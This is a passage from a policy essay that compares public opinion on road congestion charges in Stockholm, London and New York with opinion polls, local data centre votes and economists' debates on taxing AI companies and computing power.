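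Carattini and colleagues attribute the change to what people had been told. Someone who thinks a tax won't change behaviour wants the revenue used to cut emissions, while someone who sees that the tax itself cuts emissions can care about who bears the cost. This is the best evidence that the demand for earmarking comes partly from doubt that the charge will work. But environmental spending meant subsidies for efficiency and renewables in the first survey and buying emission reductions abroad in the second, which the researchers concede people may simply dislike. They also had no comparison group that made the same choices without seeing the estimates.

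The equal payment stands out because rebates usually do badly, as in Geneva. People seem to like a rebate more when they can see that it favours the poor. That fits the student experiment in the section on trial periods, where support for a toll reached 80% in groups that got all the money back. In practice, people can easily miss the payment. Switzerland already returned most of the revenue from its carbon tax on heating fuels, but in one survey only about a quarter of people knew how the state used that revenue. According to *Overcoming public resistance to carbon taxes*, people still dislike a high price even when governments redistribute the revenue.

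### When an earmark helps

Earmarking seems to help most when people doubt that the charge will work, when the revenue funds a familiar service close to the problem, and when people can see some of that service early. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* similarly finds that earmarked levies succeeded where people had ways to avoid paying and where the environmental benefit was credible and visible. German authorities introduced some waste and wastewater charges only after they had built the plants with general tax money, much as London added buses before its congestion charge began.

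An earmark helps less when people object to the price, doubt the promised improvement, or dislike the project it would fund. It can still hold a coalition of parties or interest groups together, as in Gothenburg, but that doesn't guarantee winning a referendum.

Few uses of AI levy revenue would help the people who pay it the way better buses help drivers. A driver can switch to a bus service that the congestion charge helped to improve, but a person who pays a fee on chatbot queries has no public service to switch to. The closest equivalent is probably a compute tax that funds electricity grid upgrades near data centres. If the law named the upgrades, households there would be more likely to connect them with the tax. Training for workers who lose their jobs to AI is also related to the harm, but people would have to believe that the training works.

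Earmarking is less useful for a levy that is already popular, and choosing the wrong use could reduce support, as the tunnel did in Gothenburg. Revenue is also uncertain. London's estimate fell by two thirds in little more than two years, even though engineers had studied traffic for decades. The exceptional profits of AI companies are much harder to forecast, so a government that earmarked a windfall levy for a permanent service might have to cover a shortfall from general taxes in a bad year.

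## Framing: names, purposes and questions

Earmarking changes what a charge pays for. A government, a pollster or an opponent can also leave the charge exactly as it is and change how people see it, which researchers call framing. The word covers several different things:

| What changes | Example from road pricing |
|---|---|
| The name | An "environmental charge", a "car toll" or a "congestion tax" in Stockholm |
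| The stated purpose | A fee on drivers in New York, or a way to hold down transit fares |
| The wording of the question | Whether New Yorkers support the toll, or whether the president should let it continue |
| The information that comes with it | News of lighter traffic in Stockholm, shown to people in seven countries |
| What people think the issue is about | Stockholm's charge as a moral quarrel, and later as a way to manage traffic and pay for roads |

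A city that finds a popular wording for a survey may not have found a way to win a referendum. A pollster can reword a question in an afternoon, but the subject of the debate in Stockholm took more than ten years to change, and nobody was in charge of changing it.

### What to call it

In Stockholm, supporters and opponents disagreed about what to call the charge. Eliasson thinks each name brought to mind different opinions people already held. "Toll" and "tax" remind people of things they dislike, while "charge" and "environment" have better associations. This is plausible, but the Stockholm surveys can't confirm it, because all six asked about "congestion charges". Fewer people voted yes in neighbouring municipalities whose ballots mentioned only a "congestion tax" than in the city, where the ballot also mentioned environmental charges, but voters in those municipalities had several other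 reasons to vote no.

People can also fail to recognise a local charge when a survey uses a different name for it. When Frondel and colleagues asked people in seven European countries whether they had heard of a congestion charge, 77% in the UK said yes but only 14% in Italy did, even though Milan has charged drivers since 2008. Italians may know Milan's scheme only as Area C. The same could happen with AI levies. A pollster who asked Virginians about a "compute tax" might find that hardly anyone had heard of one, though their state collects something close to it.

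### What it is for

In November 2007 Quinnipiac University asked New York City voters about Mayor Michael Bloomberg's plan to charge vehicles driving south of 86th Street. Streetsblog NYC's *TSTC Asks the Obvious, Yet Elusive, Pricing Poll Question* (2007) reprinted the question, which described a fee meant to reduce traffic. Voters opposed the charge by 61% to 33%. When the pollsters then asked whether people would support it if the money prevented a rise in transit fares, 53% said yes and 41% said no, according to Streetsblog NYC's *NYC Voters Oppose Pricing Unless it Helps Prevent a Fare Hike* (2007).

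A 20-point gain within one poll is large, but presentation doesn't explain all of it. A subway rider who hears that the charge will keep her fare down learns of a benefit that the plainer question left out, though she has to trust that it will happen. Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers Favor Pricing as Transit Funding Source* (2008) reported that 59% approved of the charge as a way to fund transit, but only 43% thought it likely that the money would go there. So at least 16% of voters approved without thinking that transit was likely to get the money.

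Naming transit as the purpose did not always win majority support, either. Quinnipiac University's *NYC Voters Back Millionaires' Tax for Subway Fix* (2017) reported that respondents opposed, by 52% to 40%, a toll on entering Manhattan that would raise money for transit. In Quinnipiac's *Mayor Adams' Job Approval Rating Drops to All-Time Low of 20%* (2025), city voters opposed the toll by 54% to 41%, even though the question mentioned both lighter traffic and money for transit. Perhaps New Yorkers trusted the transit authority less by then, or perhaps 2008 was an unusually favorable time.

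### What exactly the question asks

The answer also depends on the alternative offered. In the 2017 poll, 40% supported the toll when Quinnipiac asked about it alone. When asked to choose the better way of paying for transit, 64% chose a tax on millionaires and 21% chose congestion pricing. These results are compatible, because a voter can be willing to pay a toll and still prefer that somebody richer pays.

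A poll from early 2025 has a wider gap. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 1,203 registered voters in New York State between 31 January and 3 February, four weeks after the toll began. The Partnership for New York City, which published the poll, reported that 27% supported the toll and 47% opposed it, but 59% said President Trump should "allow congestion pricing in New York City to continue".

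The extra people can't all have been undecided. Supporters and the 26% with no view add up to 53%. Even if all of them wanted the toll to continue, another 6% must have come from its opponents, or about one opponent in eight. The real number was probably higher, since some undecided voters must have wanted the toll gone.

Both answers can be sincere because they are about different things. People asked whether they support the toll may judge the toll itself, or taxes in general, while people asked what the president should do must consider who should decide and whether to undo something that already exists. A voter in Buffalo may dislike the toll and still think that Washington should not interfere with Manhattan's streets, or that it would be silly to switch off cameras that have already been built. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand held roughly this position. According to WNYC's *New Yorkers Respond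 to Congestion Pricing*, she was sceptical of the toll and wanted many more exemptions, but said that the president should not interfere. Status quo bias would also favour the toll, because keeping it now required no change.

Kathryn Wylde, the Partnership's president, gave another reason on the same programme. She said the cost of living had made people hostile to taxes of any kind, and that those who really disliked the toll lived in Buffalo and would never have to pay it. If she is right, part of the 47% was a protest against taxes in general, which is still a real opinion that people vote on.

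The wording also leaned towards a yes. "Allow" makes ending the toll sound like interference, and a question about whether Trump should scrap an unpopular toll would probably have had a different result. Some coverage then left out the president. CBS News' headline, *6 in 10 say they want NYC congestion pricing to continue*, turned a view about what Trump should do into a wish for the toll to continue. Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday's Headlines*, which comes from supporters of the toll, was more careful and told readers that the toll hadn't suddenly become popular.

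Wylde also cited the 66% support among people who drove into the zone several times a week, and said they had not felt this way before. But a statewide poll of 1,203 voters can't have included many such drivers, and it had not questioned them before the toll began. Streetsblog mentioned another poll the same day, by the Third Avenue Institute, that found 79% of drivers opposed.

### Information and price in seven countries

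In November and December 2022, Frondel and colleagues tested whether information raises support for congestion charges in an experiment with 15,822 people, 6,613 of them in Germany and about 1,500 each in France, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain and the UK. Everyone first read that a congestion charge makes drivers cover some of the costs they cause. A random third then read that charges had cut traffic by 18% in central Stockholm and 12% in central Gothenburg, and accidents by 35% in London. Another third read that support in the two Swedish cities had been 30 to 40% before the charge and over 50% afterwards. The rest read nothing more.

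| Approved of a congestion charge | No extra information | Read about its effects | Read about later support |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Germany | 34% | 44% | 43% |
| Greece | 27% | 33% | 31% |
| Spain | 24% | 33% | 29% |
| Italy | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| France | 18% | 27% | 28% |
| Poland | 30% | 26% | 29% |

Frondel and colleagues report average gains of 9.3% and 7.1%, but these figures are percentage points and apply only to the UK, the baseline in their statistical model. Approval there rose from 34.0% to 43.3% among people who read about the effects, a 27% increase in supporters. Across all seven countries, the gains were smaller, at 7.6 points for people who read about the effects and 6.2 points for those who read about later support, from a starting level of about 29%.

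Poland was the exception. Approval was four points lower among Poles who read about the effects, and the difference from the UK is too large to be chance. Frondel and colleagues suspect the reason is that Poles are generally sceptical about climate policy.

They conclude that information campaigns are vital before a charge starts. The gains are real, and about as large as those Yang found when she told New Yorkers that a route into Manhattan had become faster. But approval stayed below half in every country. People who neither approved nor disapproved are counted here as not approving, so a referendum might have gone better. Participants also answered straight after reading, without hearing from an opponent. An opponent could have countered the claim about later support by pointing out that Gothenburg voted against its charge in 2014.

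Each person then answered a second question about a charge that "would cost you" a daily amount, picked at random from three. The amounts were £2, £5 and £10 in the UK, €2, €5 and €10 in Germany and France, and lower elsewhere.

| Approved of a congestion charge | No price named | Lowest price | Middle price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 40% | 47% | 33% | 24% |
| Germany | 40% | 62% | 45% | 30% |
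| Greece | 31% | 44% | 30% | 28% |
| Spain | 29% | 28% | 22% | 13% |
| Italy | 26% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| France | 24% | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| Poland | 28% | 43% | 33% | 27% |

Because the prices were random, the comparison between them is sound. Increasing the price from the lowest to the highest level reduced support by 23 points in the UK and 32 in Germany. The information raised support by about the same amount at every price.

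The comparison with the unpriced question is weaker. Frondel and colleagues write that a low price raised acceptance uniformly, but in France, Italy and Spain acceptance was slightly lower at even the lowest price than when the question gave no price. The unpriced question offered a neutral answer, while the priced one offered only yes, no and "don't know". Some people who had been neutral may have said yes when they no longer had that option.

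Where stating a price did raise support, Frondel and colleagues suggest that people had expected a higher one. Polls on AI levies that give no price leave respondents to guess it. Learning that the levy is £2 may relieve someone who had expected to pay £10, but it will disappoint someone who had expected to pay nothing.

### How Stockholm changed the subject

In Eliasson's account, Stockholm's charge began as a planners' proposal for efficient roads, became an environmental cause and then a moral quarrel, and ended as a technical matter. The survey figures he cites suggest why the planners persuaded so few people. In Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon, 65 to 80% of residents called congestion one of the most important urban problems, but those who worried about it were no more likely to favour a charge, and wanted more roads instead. Opponents also tended to dislike taxes and speed cameras, which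 suggests that many people put the charge in the same category.

Protecting the environment was a better way to frame the tolls. About 90% of residents in the three cities agreed that the government should spend much more on protecting nature. In the early 1990s, politicians had proposed tolls to help pay for a package of new roads, and environmentalists liked the tolls but disliked the motorways.

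Once the argument turned moral, opponents complained about the Social Democrats' broken promise and also said that the poor couldn't afford to travel and that motorists already paid their share.

The referendum resolved the complaint that nobody had asked the voters. Eliasson thinks the motorway reassured drivers, but the money could also have gone to the railways in the same package. By November 2013 the charge's former opponents had agreed to raise it, and the left and the Greens complained only that the increase was too small and too late.

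It is less certain that residents stopped seeing the charge as a tax. If they had, a dislike of taxes should have predicted opposition less well in Stockholm than in Helsinki or Lyon, which had no charge. Eliasson reports that such factors had similar effects in all three cities, and the Gothenburg researchers also found no sign that residents had put the charge in a new category. Perhaps people still thought of it as a tax but were no longer angry about it.

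### New York's toll becomes a party issue

In New York, by contrast, a partisan gap opened between 2015 and 2024. In 2015, 52% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a plan to charge for driving into central Manhattan and cut tolls elsewhere, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Move NY's Toll Swap Jacks Up Public Support for Road Pricing* (2015). In Siena's December 2024 poll of the state, Democrats were almost evenly split on the coming toll, with 40% in favour and 42% against, while Republicans opposed it by 66% to 19%.

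Trump then moved to end the toll in February 2025, and his transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, withdrew federal approval. *Roots of Resistance* (Chen, 2025) quotes Duffy calling the plan "a slap in the face to working-class Americans". He also objected that drivers' money would go to transit and not to highways. *The Politics of Congestion Pricing Have Changed* (Amor, 2025) describes how Governor Hochul presented her defence of the toll as resistance to federal overreach.

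By March, 49% of Democrats in the state and 12% of Republicans wanted to keep the toll, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Support for Congestion Pricing Keeps Rising* (2025). The gap between the parties had grown from 21 points to 37. Siena's new question named both Hochul and Trump, which must have pushed some people towards their own side. But the parties were also divided, by 43 points, when Quinnipiac polled city voters at almost the same time with a question that named neither politician.

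Republicans' answers about the president suggest how quickly this happened. In the Morning Consult poll, about two weeks before Trump acted, half of the state's Republicans said he should allow the toll to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, which began about a week after he acted, 89% of the city's Republicans approved of his move to end it. The voters and the questions differ, so the two figures don't measure a change exactly. Still, many Republicans probably had no firm view on who should decide until Trump took a position.

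Democrats also answered differently when the question was about Trump. In the Quinnipiac poll, 55% of them supported the toll but 68% disapproved of Trump's action against it, so at least 13% disapproved of his action without supporting the toll. A statewide Siena poll in May found a similar gap. Voters were split on the toll, 39% to 41%, but said by 46% to 36% that Hochul was right to keep fighting the federal government. Amor, a public relations executive, argues that the conflict helps the toll's defenders because Trump is unpopular in New York. The same conflict would presumably hurt them where a president is popular.

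The argument over Stockholm's congestion charge ended when its opponents won power and adopted it, while the argument over New York's continued because opponents who won power in Washington tried to abolish it. An AI levy that voters of both parties like could divide them just as quickly if a president attacked it by name.

### Unfairness and distrust

Some complaints persisted however the charge was framed. In the 2008 poll that found 59% approval, voters also agreed by 58% to 36% with a statement that the charge would be unfair. Seventeen years later, a man from the Bronx called WNYC to say that traffic had moved from rich neighbourhoods to his, and that people on low incomes were paying for other people's quiet streets. Wylde answered that poorer drivers could apply for relief and that the average driver earned substantially more than the average subway rider. Rachel Weinberger, a transport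 researcher whom Chen interviewed, said that a return subway trip with her two children cost almost $18, about twice the toll. Both points are reasonable, but they don't help drivers who have no convenient train.

A stagehand from Jersey City told the same programme that he had opposed the toll until he found that it saved him about 15 minutes each way. He now thought the toll worked, but he still resented that the money went to New York's transit and none of it to New Jersey's.

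Distrust has also lasted, and some of it is justified. The transit authority that receives the toll opened a new rail terminal under Grand Central more than ten years late and billions of dollars over budget. Chen argues that campaigners should take such grievances seriously, although the evidence is five interviews with experts, advocates and former officials, most of whom favour the toll. A better name is unlikely to win over people who distrust the agency that chose it. In London, which had charged drivers since 2003, 1,070 of the 9,680 responses to a 2021 consultation still called the charge just another tax or a way to make money.

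## What people say about taxing AI

Almost all the evidence on public opinion about AI levies comes from American polls, several of them from groups that want the levies. In July 2026, Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling organisation, asked voters about a tax on AI companies. Working Families Power, the partner of a small progressive party, paid for a survey of working-class voters. The New Republic published it first, and Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* covered it in more detail. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) is a set of slides from a firm that also tests which videos win support for Democrats.

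Two other pollsters have less at stake. Verasight, a commercial company, ran two surveys in June 2026, the *June 2026 AI Survey* and *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*. Just Capital, which published *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, is a non-profit that studies what the public expects of companies.

| Poll | Who answered | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
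| Blue Rose Research, 11 March 2026 | 6,594 people | Hold tech companies financially responsible for jobs that AI eliminates | 55% |
| Verasight, 3–8 June 2026 | 1,000 adults | Tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend (one of seven ideas to tick) | 40% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 849 adults | Move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund | 69% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 841 adults | The same, with Senator Sanders named | 64% |
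| Data for Progress, July 2026 | Voters | Tax AI companies to fund job training for displaced workers | 74% |
| | | The same tax, to fund job creation | 74% |
| | | The same tax, to expand unemployment insurance | 70% |
| | | The same tax, to fund a universal basic income | 59% |
| Working Families Power, 2026 | 2,511 working-class registered voters | Tax large companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for an unemployment fund | 69% |
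| Just Capital | US public | Everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate | 65% |

Data for Progress published its results in a post that gave the percentages but not the questions or the sample size. Still, its 70% figure for unemployment insurance is close to the 69% that Working Families Power found for a similar idea.

Verasight's 40% comes from a different kind of question, which let respondents tick as many of the seven ideas as they would ask policymakers to adopt. Someone who mildly liked the tax could leave its box empty, so the other 60% did not all oppose it. The tax and dividend still came first, narrowly ahead of free retraining (37%), easier access to unemployment benefits (36%) and an end to tax breaks for data centres (36%). Only 18% ticked a ban on AI, and 9% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

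Polls disagree about what people want the money spent on. In the Data for Progress poll, a basic income, meaning a regular payment to everybody, was 15 points less popular than job training. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect people from job losses, 54% chose creating well-paid jobs and 17% chose direct payments. But Just Capital reports that a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice in almost every group. The exception was the youngest adults, who preferred ownership stakes, retraining and similar investments. Job training is more closely related to the harm than cash payments are, and that kind of link helped with earmarked road charges, but these results are too mixed to show that it would help here.

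People also seem to like the benefits more than the tax. Among the working-class voters, 84% supported free training for workers displaced by AI. The tax on companies was the least popular idea in that poll, even though the respondents would not have paid it themselves.

### Half the stock of the AI companies

In its larger June survey, Verasight ran an experiment on the windfall levy that Senator Sanders had proposed. Respondents read about legislation requiring AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American ...". Verasight told a random half that the proposal came from Sanders and the other half that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% among those told it was Sanders's proposal and 69% among the rest, a gap that could just about be due to chance in samples of this size.

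Naming Sanders made more difference among Republicans. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59% of them supported the transfer when the question left out his name and 48% when it included it. A drop of this kind is easy to believe, because New York's toll divided the parties further once Trump and Hochul fought over it. Its size is less certain. Support also fell from 81% to 69% among people under 30, although Sanders is popular with the young, which suggests that the figures for small groups are noisy.

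When Verasight asked about the stock transfer, neither half of the sample could answer "not sure". In the same survey, 56% chose that answer when asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, and 35% chose it when asked who should have the final say in such disputes. If a third of the supporters and a third of the opponents of the stock transfer had been unsure, support would have been 46% and opposition 21%, which is still more than two to one but no longer a majority of the public. Even without Sanders's name attached, only 21% strongly supported the transfer.

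The phrase "owned by the American public" probably helped as well. In August 2025, when the federal government had just arranged to take a large stake in the chipmaker Intel, just 23% of American voters thought such stakes in private companies were appropriate, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). In July 2026 CNBC also found voters wary of government ownership, according to Opinion Today (2026). A fund that holds half of a company's stock for the public would presumably be a government fund, so opponents of the Sanders plan could call it government ownership.

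Opinion on government stakes is mixed, though. The Washington Times (2025) covered a survey of 600 people, from the same week as Napolitan's, in which the pollster found clear support in both parties for the Intel deal. Voters may dislike public ownership in general and still approve of a particular case.

### What respondents did not hear

None of the questions in the table mentions a downside for the respondent, such as AI services that might become more expensive or free versions that companies might cut back. A pollster could ask whether people would support the tax if a $20 subscription rose to $21.50, or if free chatbots answered fewer questions a day.

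One survey did mention costs to consumers, but as something the policy would prevent. In December 2025, Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, tested replies to the argument that America should build more data centres for jobs, growth and competition with China. One reply was that tech companies should pay their fair share "instead of passing the costs onto consumers". It beat the argument for building by 44 points, while a reply that called for slowing or stopping construction won by only four. The more popular reply depends on the government being able to make companies pay without their customers paying too, which opponents of an AI tax would dispute.

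Some polls ask more leading questions, and high support on these is weak evidence of public opinion. The 1,016 voters in Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) first read that data centres had raised home energy bills, polluted air and water, and used billions in public money while creating few jobs. The pollster then asked them about a law that "forces Big Tech, not taxpayers, to pay".

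Blue Rose Research came closest to giving both sides. It offered people two statements and let them say they weren't sure:

| Statement in favour of the levy's aims | Statement against | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI, and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates | They should profit as much as the free market allows | 55% | 24% | 21% |
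| The priority should be help for workers who lose jobs to AI, even if it limits tech companies' profits | The priority should be incentives for innovation, so that America outcompetes the world | 58% | 20% | 22% |

Excluding undecided respondents, 70% chose the first statement in the top row, almost the same as the 69% in Verasight's question, where everybody had to take a side. So including an opposing statement doesn't seem to have lowered support much, though the two questions differ in other ways.

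But the opposing statements were weak. A company lobbying against a tax would probably talk about prices, or about jobs and investment moving abroad, rather than defend its right to unlimited profits. The statement about outcompeting the world raises a real objection, but it ends with a concession that tech companies may "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) gives better arguments against the stock transfer: it takes private property by force, could discourage investment and drive AI development offshore, and rests on forecasts of job losses that may turn out wrong. We don't know how many of the 69% would still support the transfer after hearing these arguments.

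### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American towns and counties voted on 41 local measures on data centres, none of which was a tax on AI. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side in favour of limits won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that favoured data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

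Opponents of data centers had also won all six votes earlier in the year. In one of them, in June, residents of Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, voted for a permanent ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). Three more measures, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due for a vote in December.

Two of the votes limited what the public might have to pay towards a data centre, but neither put a new tax on one. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted in April to require voter approval for tax increment financing districts over $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In such a district, the city pays up front for things like roads and pipes and recovers the cost from the extra property tax that the new development brings. In November, voters in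 Perry, Ohio, required developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.

These results are stronger evidence than polls in one respect, because voters were making an actual decision. But the measures come from places where a data centre was already in dispute, and its opponents often proposed them. In Port Washington, for example, a residents' group collected the signatures that put the question on the ballot. The 46 wins out of 47 therefore don't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

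National opinion leans in the same direction. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Of the opponents, 72% named electricity costs as part of the reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Three months earlier, Russell and colleagues had found 36% in favour, 32% against and 32% unsure. Part of the change must come from the method, since the earlier survey was online and many more people in it were undecided. Still, many people seem to have made up their minds within a few months, and the most common reason opponents gave was a cost to themselves.

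Worry about electricity bills could help or hurt a compute tax. Someone who blames data centres for her bill may be glad to see them taxed, but the same worry would count against the tax if she came to believe it was adding to her bill. The local votes also fit the pattern of the road charges more closely than they seem to, because people tend to be wary of change until they get used to it. A ban keeps a town as it is, while a congestion charge or an AI levy changes something.

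### Starting from a majority

Just before congestion charging began in Stockholm, Gothenburg and New York City, only about a third of people with an opinion supported it. For AI levies, the share is around 70%. A city introducing a congestion charge can therefore hope that opinion will improve, while a government introducing an AI levy has to worry about losing its majority.

Timing explains part of the gap. The road figures date from the last weeks before launch, when drivers knew the price and the start date. AI levies are still mostly ideas, and road charges were also more popular at that stage. In New York State, support fell by 23 points between the 2019 plan and the eve of the toll, and support in Stockholm also fell as its trial approached. On Goodwin's curve, AI levies have not yet reached the stage where people work out who will pay.

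We can roughly estimate how far support could fall at that stage. In the seven-country experiment by Frondel and colleagues, approval of a congestion charge was at most 16 points lower when the question named the highest price than when it named none. A fall of that size would reduce Verasight's 69% for the stock transfer to 53%, and Data for Progress's 59% for a basic income to 43%. A 23-point fall, like New York's, would reduce support for the stock transfer to 46%.

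Neither comparison is exact. Frondel's participants had already read that drivers would pay the charge, whereas many supporters of a tax on AI companies probably assume they would pay nothing, so a price might surprise them more. Support in New York, on the other hand, fell over almost six years, a period that included a governor's last-minute reversal.

In May 2026, Oregon voters soundly rejected a statewide rise in petrol tax and vehicle registration fees, charges that plainly fall on them, as Bartholomew and Miller (2026) report in *Despite hearty rejection of gas tax, Oregonians are far from sour*. In the same election, they passed every local measure that funded roads closer to home. So they accepted some road taxes, but they wanted the money spent nearby, or perhaps trusted local authorities more with it.

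### Few payers, and unpopular ones

Support for AI levies may hold up much better than support for a road charge would, because the companies that would pay are few and people are suspicious of them. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019, and 47% said the reverse. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found that distrust of Big Tech crosses party lines. When Blue Rose Research asked who should pay for a programme to protect workers from AI, 49% chose the companies that profit most from AI and 27% chose people worth more than $50 million. Among Trump voters the margin was wider, at 50% to 20%.

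In 2017, New York voters much preferred taxing millionaires to charging drivers, because someone richer would pay. A tax on AI companies has the same advantage, and people prefer it to a tax on the rich.

Most people would also find the cost hard to notice. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use. Higher subscription prices would not change the other 97%'s bills. In a Verasight survey, 63% said AI companies had had no impact on their own finances.

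But far more people use the free versions than subscribe. About half of the adults in the same Verasight survey used AI tools at least a few times a week. A company that owed a fee on every query could respond by allowing free users fewer queries, and tens of millions of people who had never paid anything would see the change. The companies' owners also include people who aren't billionaires. In a Blue Rose Research survey from December 2025, 38% of people had a retirement or investment account, and many such accounts hold shares in large technology companies.

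AI companies are also less unpopular than talk of a backlash suggests. In Verasight's June survey, 37% thought they did more harm than good, 27% thought the opposite, and the rest saw about equal amounts of each. That puts them close to oil and gas companies (40% harm, 25% good), and they are viewed much more favorably than social media companies (51% and 16%). Some of their remaining goodwill comes from people who use their products, whom a per-use fee would affect. I would guess that a levy on profits or shares would keep majority support more easily than a fee that changes what users get, but no poll has compared the two.

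### Trust in the government that would collect it

Americans want the government to control AI companies but doubt that it will do it well. In Verasight's June survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15% said the companies should. Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But in a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 67% thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. In the survey by Russell and colleagues, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI and 25% trusted the Republicans, while a majority trusted neither or didn't know.

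Distrust of the companies is at least as strong. In the CBS poll, 78% believed AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought the companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public.

Distrust of AI companies is a reason to tax them, but distrust of the government may weaken support for a levy, because a voter who favors a tax to fund job training may not believe that the training will happen. In 2008 New York's pollsters measured this doubt by also asking whether transit was likely to get the money from a congestion charge. Nobody seems to have asked the matching question about an AI tax, though it would be easy to add to the next poll.

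The doubts are strongest among the people who most want a levy. In the CBS poll, 80% of Democrats expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate uses of AI, compared with 47% of Republicans. Democrats also gave the most support to moving AI companies' stock into a public fund, with 82% in favor when the question didn't name Sanders. With a Republican president in office, a fund set up now would be run by an administration that most of the fund's supporters did not vote for.

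## Taxes on computing power and fees per use

Pollsters can ask about "a tax on AI companies" without specifying what the government would measure or how prices would change. Legislators have to decide both, and their choices largely determine whether ordinary people would notice the levy. Stockholm's drivers could get used to the congestion charge because they paid it on the way to work. Most taxes on computing power would reach the public only as a tiny part of other prices. A fee on tokens would be just as hard to notice for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but someone who runs AI agents, programs that work through long tasks by themselves, would see it on the bill.

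### What a compute tax could measure

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, separates taxes on equipment, such as chips and data centres, from taxes on what the equipment produces, such as tokens and images. He thinks a tax on the AI services that consumers buy is really just a sales tax. That leaves at least four things a compute tax could measure:

| What the government measures | Who would owe the tax | How companies could pay less |
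|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Data centre operators or chip importers | Put the chips in another country |
| Calculations performed | AI developers or the data centres they use | Write more efficient software, or compute abroad |
| Rented computing time | The AI companies that rent it | Build their own data centres |
| Electricity | Data centre operators | Save power, or build elsewhere |

Electricity is the easiest to measure because utilities already read the meters. Counting calculations comes closer to measuring the work that AI does, and the European Union's AI Act uses the number of calculations used to train a model as a rough sign of its risk. But the count falls as software improves. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, imagine a model that writes the code for a website. If its engineers find a way to produce the same code with half the calculations,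 the tax halves, although the code replaces as much of a programmer's work as before.

A tax on rented computing time could be a percentage of the rental bill, which would make the tax higher for time on better chips. Large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. Faivre and Cen point out that the government could tax that internal use too, but only at a fixed rate per hour, because there is no rental bill.

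### Economists' objections and the replies

Albrecht's main objection rests on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that under certain assumptions, governments should tax what consumers buy but not what firms use to make it. Suppose a firm can do a job with either $100 of computing power or a worker who costs $105. A 10% compute tax raises the cost of the computing power to $110, so the firm hires the worker. The job then uses $5 more in resources than necessary, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

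Supporters of the tax can reach the opposite conclusion by changing one detail of this example. If the $105 consists of a $95 wage and $10 in payroll tax, the worker is really the cheaper choice, because the payroll tax moves money to the government without using up any labour or materials. The firm prefers the machine only because the government taxes the worker. Representative Greg Casar of Texas makes this argument for an AI tax, which he thinks would help to cancel the tax break that companies get for automating a job. Albrecht quotes a similar complaint about payroll taxes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson but concludes that the government should fix the tax on workers before creating one on machines. In the example, cutting the payroll tax would work as well as taxing the machine, though the government would need to replace the lost revenue.

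The two sides also disagree about whether slowing AI down is a drawback. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a compute tax would hold back productivity, especially by deterring small firms from adopting AI. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, whom Albrecht quotes, calls the tax a "sensible policy lever" because it would slow automation. Casar (2026) takes the same view in the American Prospect article *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, calling slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers time to adapt.

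Albrecht suggests that the right tax on computing power could be negative. A congestion charge makes drivers pay for delaying others, but a company that trains a model may help others, who learn from its work or build on it. If so, the same logic implies that the government should subsidise the company. He doesn't press the point, because he distrusts arguments that rest on externalities nobody has measured. Faivre and Cen make a stronger case about the harm that data centres do to their neighbours, since people can measure higher electricity bills and lower water pressure.

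The critics have the better case on revenue, at least for now. Albrecht quotes Anton Korinek, who takes the threat to jobs seriously, as expecting a compute tax to raise only "a little bit of money". If the government tried to raise more with a high rate, the waste in the $105 example would grow faster than the revenue. ITIF adds that the tax base isn't collapsing. It estimates that labour's share of national income, about 57%, would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1% a year, though that average is weak evidence of what AI will do. But Gordon and Patel cite forecasts in which AI leaves American federal debt lower after thirty years in every scenario, including one with mass displacement of workers, so there is less reason to fear for public finances than for jobs.

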